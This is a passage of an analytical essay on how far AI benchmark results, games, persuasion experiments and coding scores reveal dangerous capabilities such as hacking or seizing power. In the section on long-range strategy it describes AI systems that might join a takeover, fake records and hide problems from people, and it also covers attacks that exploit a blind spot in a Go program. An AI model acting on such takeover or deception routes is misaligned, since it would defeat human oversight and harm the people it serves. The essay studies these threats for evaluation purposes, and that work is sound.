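Task B is harder than task A for systems with an ability below 1.33 and easier for systems above it. An evaluator who had tested only weak systems would conclude that B is the harder task. If a system with an ability of 3 then failed A, which happens in 18% of attempts, she might conclude that it can't do B, even though it would succeed at B 98% of the time.

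The order also depends on the required success rate. To succeed half the time, a system needs an ability of 0 for A and 1 for B, so B is harder. To succeed 90% of the time, it needs an ability of 4.4 for A but only 2.1 for B, so A is harder.

With real tests, too, which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the model's ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects AI test results, uses the two-parameter formula to place models and benchmarks on a single index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index has an expected score of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

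Nobody knows the slope of a harmful feat, though it affects how much warning there would be. As ability rises from 0 to 2, the chance of success rises from 12% to 88% at task B, but only from 50% to 73% at task A. If a harmful feat resembled B, systems could go from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding within one generation. If it resembled A, systems that scored poorly on most tests would occasionally succeed.

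METR's time-horizon curve can't show this kind of reversal because it is fitted with a slope for each system rather than for each task. The method therefore assumes that longer tasks are harder for every system.

### Systems with two abilities

Different slopes change the order of the tasks, but a system with more ability still has a better chance at every task. This may not be true if tasks draw on separate abilities. Suppose success at repairing a program depends only on coding, and success at a long campaign in a strategy game depends only on planning. Both tasks have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.

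| System | Coding ability | Planning ability | Chance at the repair | Chance at the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 27% | 88% |

The repair is easier for X and the campaign is easier for Y. No choice of difficulties and slopes can fit these results with a single ability per system, because the system with the higher ability would do better at both tasks, and systems with equal ability would have the same chance at each. Averaging coding and planning gives both systems 2.5, which hides the only differences between them.

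Suppose a network break-in has a coding stage as difficult as the repair and a planning stage as difficult as the campaign, and that success at one doesn't affect the other. X and Y each have a 24% chance of completing both stages alone. If X does the coding and Y does the planning, the chance rises to 78%, so an evaluator who tests each system separately would badly underestimate what someone could do with both.

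In other tasks, one ability can make up for another. A system that plans poorly but codes well might write a program that searches through possible plans. Success would then depend on having a high enough total of the two abilities, so a test of planning alone would make the system look weaker than it is.

People and language models also differ in which version of a puzzle is easier for them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used Raven's matrices, in which the test taker works out the missing cell of a 3 × 3 pattern. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles in an earlier study, but only about 44% of a text version made of letters and symbols. The ten AI models did better on the text version than on the picture version. The two versions used different puzzles, and only nine people took each form of the text version, so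 the size of the gap is uncertain.

In another of their tests, the player searches a row of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't hold one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 in one image-only version, and 0.99 when the researchers added text describing the same boxes. People's scores did not differ significantly by format.

### Putting AI results on one scale

Researchers have nevertheless fitted single scales to AI results. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts chess Elo ratings by treating every test question as a player that wins when an AI system gets it wrong. A system rated 400 points above a question has ten-to-one odds of answering it correctly. This is the Rasch formula apart from the units and an adjustment for uncertain ratings, so it assumes the same slope for every question.

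On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the 2012 system AlexNet has a rating of 1586 and the 2022 system ConvNeXt-Large has a rating of 2035. If AlexNet has an even chance of classifying a photograph correctly, ConvNeXt-Large should have about a 93% chance.

Sun and colleagues checked the assumption of a common order on six datasets, ranging from photographs to driving. The ratings agreed almost perfectly with average scores, but this is weak evidence because both come from the same results. A better check compares systems' predicted and actual scores on questions at each level of difficulty. The average error was between 1.7 and 6.6 percentage points, but this check also used results that had helped set the ratings.

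Each dataset has its own scale. The best system for coding problems has a rating of 1940, which can't be meaningfully compared with ConvNeXt-Large's rating of 2035 on photographs, because no results connect photographs with code.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does connect different kinds of test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all possible pairs. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one show how the two compare in difficulty. Models that have taken only one of them can then go on the same scale. The formula is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks:

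score = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. The method finds the values that best match the known scores. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

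Ho and colleagues write that the method assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They chose the method because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see whether it would give useful results.

A single capability number for each model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. It explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so one number summarises the broad progress of AI models well.

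The index is less informative about what a particular model can do. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were training their models for different things.

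Like other measures based on AI results, the index is least reliable for very hard tests. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models did well.

People also disagree about whether equal steps on the index mean equal gains. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the steps come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. This objection seems right, since stretching part of the capability scale and adjusting the score curves to match would leave the predictions unchanged.

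### Scoring tasks on many scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) score every question on 18 separate scales rather than one. Each scale measures a different demand, and the demands include logical reasoning, understanding other minds and several fields of knowledge. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model scored 16,108 test questions using written rubrics that describe every level. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but at level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

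Every AI system gets an ability level for each demand. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure because the task requires a second ability of 4 and the system has only 2, and its high third ability doesn't make up for the difference.

If tasks worked exactly like this, one task would be at least as hard as another for every system only if it demanded at least as much on every scale. For example, a task with demands of 0, 4, 3 and 2 is at least as hard as the task above. But a task with demands of 3, 1, 1 and 0 can't be ranked against the task above, because some systems could do only this task and others could do only the one above.

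If tasks were rated on several scales, one for each ability, failing a task would rule out a harmful feat in some cases. A system that fails a task demanding level 4 in planning and nothing else has planning below 4, so it can't do any feat that demands at least that much planning. A Pokémon game also demands vision and memory, so a failure there doesn't show which ability was too low. Completing a task shows that a system can do a harmful feat only if the feat demands no more than the task on any scale.

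One of the scales measures volume, because a test can be hard even when each part is easy. A pupil who gets each addition right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right, even though the tenth is no harder than the first. A long cyberattack may be difficult partly for this reason. If so, a system that could find and correct its mistakes might complete the attack without being any better at the individual steps.

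The demand levels of a task don't depend on which systems have attempted it, so evaluators who know the steps of a harmful task could score its demands in advance. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models. A predictor trained on the demand levels forecast success at individual questions better than predictors that used the text of the question, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The study also found that larger models gained mainly in knowledge, while models trained to reason at length gained in logic, mathematics and understanding other minds.

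The method still relies on people choosing the right demands. Zhou and colleagues took most of theirs from research on human and animal minds and adapted them for AI. If AI systems have a weakness that no human or animal shares, the profile may miss it. The test questions were also far shorter than any serious attack.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

One argument for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores and proposed a general factor of intelligence. Factor analysis estimates a few hidden quantities that explain why scores rise and fall together. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation.

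If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 54%. With four tests, it is 62.5%, so shares from different studies are only roughly comparable.

In people, the general factor explains 40–50% of the variation, as Ilić and Gignac (2023) note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. It usually explains more in AI models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed 96 configurations, some of which are the same model with different reasoning settings. The lowest of the four figures below comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used estimates for many missing scores. The figure for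 Ilić and Gignac comes from Krakauer's paper.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

These figures show whether the same models do well on different tests. They don't establish a common order of tasks, because the calculation ignores which test is harder. Suppose four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on one test and 10, 40, 70 and 100 on another. The correlation is perfect and one component explains all the variation, yet the second test is harder for the two weaker models and easier for the two stronger ones.

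Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu mentions earlier studies that found three factors in one set of results and eight in another, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. In Zhu's own data, the standard rules supported a single factor. But with the linear methods that worked best, three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one did, while one factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

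*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The best overall had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The paper also found that changes raising a model's score on one benchmark can go with lower scores on another.

### Systems and tasks outside the sample

Part of the common factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose coding and planning scores are unrelated among models released in the same year, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the average score on each rises by 2 points a year. Across five years of models, the correlation between the two would be 0.89, and a single component would explain 94% of the variation. But among models from the same year, coding scores would not help predict which model was better at planning.

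Real data show some of this effect. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. In Zhu's data, release date explained half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score predicted by release date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%, so a substantial common factor remained.

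Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Four models are too few to show that the common factor is splitting apart, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Epoch AI's essay considers two explanations for the common factor. One is that a single underlying ability determines how well a model does very different tasks, so developers can't make it better at one without making it better at the others. The other is that the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The reassuring form of the inference is much safer under the first explanation, because under the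 second a developer could improve one dangerous ability and not the others.

The essay finds a little evidence for the second explanation in a smaller component of the scores, called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. But the component was only borderline significant, and the essay doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

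A common factor describes the systems in the sample, and those systems are similar in many ways. Krakauer points out that developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, with known benchmarks in mind. Hardy and colleagues add that many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models, so thousands of entries provide much less evidence than thousands of independent models would.

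A system trained in another way may not fit the pattern. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else, so failing every language test would not have been evidence of how well it played go. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that highly specialised models may score low on the index even if they are very capable in their field. If someone trained a model mainly to break into networks, a low general score would not show that it was harmless.

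The common factor may also fail to extend to new kinds of task. One test would be to find an unusual task that developers had not trained for and see whether the common factor predicts models' scores on it. Epoch AI's essay suggests this test but notes that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and refitted the model to produce a separate cyber index. This was possible because many AI models already had scores on such benchmarks, whereas no model has a score for seizing power.

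## Games and strategic planning as indicators

There is no test score for an AI system's ability to seize power, so people often look at how well it plays strategy games. Like anyone attempting a takeover, a chess player faces an opponent who wants to stop her, and she has to think several moves ahead. People worry that a system that beats every human at strategy could also out-plan them in business, politics or war. They take a system's failure to finish a children's video game as reassurance that it has no chance of doing so.

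Both forms rely on the assumption that planning is one ability that works in the world much as it does on a board. But games make planning unusually easy for a machine. The rules of chess are fixed and complete, so a program can calculate which position a move leads to, while a company that cuts its prices can only guess how its rivals will react. A chess program's goal is also set from the start, and it can easily play millions of practice games. Every game ends with a clear result, which makes it possible to measure which way of playing works better. Someone planning a coup gets perhaps one attempt, and historians may still disagree decades later about which of the plotters' decisions mattered.

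### What chess was expected to show

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and that when invited to play, it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

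These guesses were reasonable given what chess demands of people. A human master needs years of study, a good memory and sound judgement about which moves to consider. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, and overtook one of the strongest existing chess programs after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The same method worked for go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

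A person's chess skill is evidence of their other abilities because people all become good at chess in roughly the same way. Deep Blue and AlphaZero became good at it in other ways, none of which would have helped them run a company.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Even within one game, a highly rated program can have serious weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest publicly available go program, plays far better than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how the copy would respond to any position, but couldn't inspect the network's internal settings. It won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, although training it took less than 14% of the computing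 power used to train KataGo.

An attacking program beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by getting it to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. The attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Yet the attacker itself loses to amateurs.

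No single rating per player can describe these results. On the Elo scale, a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. That would put the attacker far above KataGo and even further above any professional, so an amateur would have almost no chance against it. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had suggested that circular results, like those in rock-paper-scissors, become rarer as players of games like go become stronger.

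The results also contradict the reassuring inference that a system that fails at an easy task will fail at harder ones. People find it much easier to beat an amateur than to beat KataGo, but the attacker can beat KataGo and not an amateur.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but a new attacker won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
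- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move.
- They built a go program on a different type of neural network, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People can barely tell them apart and find them all easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

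A rating measures average performance against the usual opponents, but a system's worst performance matters more when opponents can study it and keep trying. People might therefore be able to stop an AI that plans better than they do by finding its weaknesses. However, the attackers in these studies played a great many practice games against a frozen copy of the system, and people trying to stop a real takeover might have neither the copy nor the practice. An AI system that could talk to millions of people might also search for their weaknesses in much the same way.

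### Language models at chess and Pokémon

Programs such as KataGo play only one game. Language models learn from text on almost every subject, so their results in games might seem better evidence of a general ability to plan.

In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for AI competitions, held a chess tournament for language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated o3's rating at about 1200, roughly that of a casual club player. Free chess programs are rated above 3000. Carlsen's estimate would be a poor guide to how well o3 could play with the right tools, since a model that can run code can run a chess program.

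Pokémon became a popular test in February 2025, when Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at *Pokémon Red*. The model earned three of the game's eight badges but spent days stuck in one cave. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in about 800 hours. An independent engineer had built its harness, which read information directly from the game's memory and gave the model a text map of where it had been.

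By July 2026 models needed less help. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the first games, with a harness that showed it only images of the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also finished the game from screenshots.

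Getting lost in Pokémon was never strong evidence that AI models were safe, because the models that got lost could already write useful software. Much of their trouble was with seeing the screen and remembering where they had been, which people find easy and machines find hard (Moravec's paradox). Anyone who was reassured by these failures lost that reassurance within about a year and a half.

Finishing Pokémon is not strong evidence of strategic skill either, since a player who loses a battle can try again and the internet is full of guides to the game. A better test is *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends. OpenAI cites a run in which the model beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges, which it can't have memorised.

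### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses puzzle games that are new to the player and come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. The score depends on how much of each game the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the history becomes too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary.

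| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It adds that many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

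OpenAI investigated Sol's low score in July 2026. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

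According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with human-like general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. That is a good reason to compare models with the Standard harness, but judging what harm a model could do requires its score with the best harness an attacker could get. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, so an attacker would not have had to build anything.

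The harness affects how much an evaluator can infer from a failed game. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can learn unfamiliar games, and that a model without this ability always fails. A failure lowers that chance to about 5% if the harness makes a capable model fail 5% of the time, but only to about 38% if the harness makes a capable model fail 60% of the time.

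Other harnesses have also produced large differences in scores. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an official score of 30.16% for the model. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for the same model with its own harness, though it has an interest in promoting its product. But more tools don't always help. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which covers the public games, an entry with memory and the ability to run code scored 5.2% in May 2026, while another entry that month scored 63.1%.

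Human results on ARC-AGI-3 also need careful interpretation. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48%. ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels when run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after the systems could solve the games.

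Astra also wrote its own tools when a third harness let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it built a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Coding ability can make up for weak planning like this.

By 20 November 2026, several models scored at or near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives one score per model, and the scores probably don't all come from the same harness, since its 99.95% for GPT-6 is far above Astra's result in the Standard harness. Scores on the older, non-interactive ARC puzzles would have been a poor guide to these results. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

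ARC Prize does not claim that these results amount to general intelligence. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so even a perfect score does not show how a model would plan against people who change their minds.

### Diplomacy, shops and war games

Some planning tests involve other people, or simulations of them. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They make deals in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

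In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. One part of the program predicted what every player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model then wrote messages to suit the plan.

Diplomacy resembles politics more than chess does because its players negotiate. But each round of talks lasted only five minutes, every player knew all the possible moves, and the AI player, Cicero, had learned from records of tens of thousands of human games. Cicero's opponents also had no reason to look for weaknesses peculiar to a program, whereas KataGo's attackers did.

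Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, tests whether an AI agent can run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each step is easy, but the agent has to keep making sensible decisions for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but it ended its worst run with less than $500. Models sometimes misunderstood a delivery date and never recovered, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

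A harder version followed in November 2025, with a full simulated year and suppliers who might try to cheat the agent. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. The best agents were improving quickly but still fell far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and partly because staff talked it into discounts. Simulated customers don't try to trick the shopkeeper for fun. Later versions, with newer models and better tools, did better in the office, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded one to give its stock away.

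War games are the closest of these tests to the harmful feats people worry about, but they are the hardest to score. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. The models tried to deceive their opponents and predict their moves, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games but won most of those with a fixed deadline, so an evaluator could have judged it a weak or a strong strategist depending on whether the games had a deadline.

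War games played by models show how the models behave in a written scenario. The winner depends on the designer's assumptions about what would work in a real war, and those can't be tested by experiment. If no humans play, the game also can't show whether the models would plan better than people.

### Whether more intelligence helps with long-range strategy

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, argued in 2022 that AI's main advantage would be in short, well-defined tasks. They accepted that AI might far surpass people in fields such as hacking and engineering, but doubted that it would have a similar advantage in long-range strategy.

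Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a piece of software or the design of a bridge. A long-term goal, such as making a country richer over a generation, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out. Humans trying to stop a takeover would have short-term AI systems to help them, so Barak and Edelman compare an AI that makes its own long-term plans with people who have AI engineers and advisers. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have an overwhelming advantage.

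Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. Weather forecasts get worse with each extra day ahead, until the best computer model is no better than the average for the season, and they think the same is true of economies and politics. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise extends this only to about 40 days.

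Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives and politicians earned more than people in professions such as medicine and engineering, but had lower scores. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

Long tasks are also harder to learn by trial and error, because a system has to reach a result before it can learn from it. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system completes 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time. AlphaZero could practise because chess has few legal moves and a program can return to any position and try something else, whereas nobody can restart a country's economy to try another policy.

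Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who previously led alignment work at OpenAI, agreed that short, well-defined decisions would tend to suit AI best. He called the argument from test scores the weakest part of the essay. He replied that chief executives are still unusually clever and that the tests miss many kinds of ability. He added that experience matters a great deal and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. He thought the high pay of chief executives was, if anything, evidence that their ability has a large effect.

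Christiano's more important objection was that an AI takeover might not require superhuman long-range strategy. If AI systems were much better than people at short tasks, people would have to rely on some of them to contain the others, and the defenders might join the takeover. Even with only ordinary skill at long-term planning, the systems could use their superior short-term skills to fake records and hide problems. One reply was that some of this tampering would come to light and hurt the companies using the systems, giving them a strong reason to fix it. Christiano thought that AI would probably not take over, but put the risk at 10–20%.

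Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison with the weather. She argued that weather settles into a stable long-run pattern, but wealth and technology can keep growing, so an early advantage may increase rather than disappear. Barak and Edelman answered that the predictable part of such growth is usually simple enough to forecast with a simple method. This may be true of forecasting, but a planner can also respond to events. A driver who can't predict the traffic half an hour ahead still arrives sooner by reacting well at each junction. Similarly, an AI that noticed changes faster than its rivals could gain an advantage without predicting further ahead.

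Chess also offers evidence against Barak and Edelman's picture of human leaders with AI advisers. As they acknowledge, teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. Whether chief executives will also stop adding anything depends on how much business lacks the features that make chess easy for machines.

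### Evidence from persuasion

Barak and Edelman also doubted that greater intelligence would make an AI vastly better at manipulation. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows that intelligence has limited use there. A commenter replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting a dog to give up a bone, since they can distract it or offer it something it wants more.

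Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this disagreement in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

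| Human persuaders | Points gained by the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They still did only about one point better than the tournament's top performers, which is well within the margin of error. Winning formal debates, a game with judges and rules, may therefore be a weak indicator of how well someone changes minds in private.

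Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly human writing speed and message length. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true.

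In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

These results count against the view that people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in short written conversations. They also fit Barak and Edelman's wider claim quite well, because the AI won a short task with a clear goal, apparently by delivering information quickly rather than by finding a cleverer strategy.

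When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that all the conversations were between strangers.

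Taking power would require people to keep cooperating for months while opponents argued with them, and a single 14-minute conversation doesn't test that. But an AI system could talk to the same people every week, and to millions of them at once, which no team of canvassers could do. The experiments didn't measure whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

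## Software engineering as an indicator of hacking ability

Hacking has much more in common with software engineering than seizing power has with chess. A programmer fixing a bug reads other people's code, works out what it actually does, tries an input, studies the error and tries again. Someone trying to break into the same program does nearly all of this too, often with the same tools.

Computers can also check automatically whether a software engineering or hacking task succeeded. A repaired program passes its tests, and a successful intruder retrieves a file that can't be reached without breaking in. Developers can therefore test and train models on thousands of such tasks, which they can't do with coups or election campaigns. This makes software engineering the strongest case for inferring a dangerous capability from an ordinary one.

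OpenAI's results support the inference that skill at software engineering indicates skill at hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored even higher. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI attributed the improvement to compaction, a technique for summarising older material that also raised scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had included compaction to help the model with long programming jobs.

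Coding scores less reliably predict how hacking ability changes from one model to the next. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. Yet the two did about equally well on an internal test of ordinary programming work, so an evaluator with only the programming scores would have expected no change in hacking ability. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI counted an attack as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 56% of the time.

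### What an attack needs besides code

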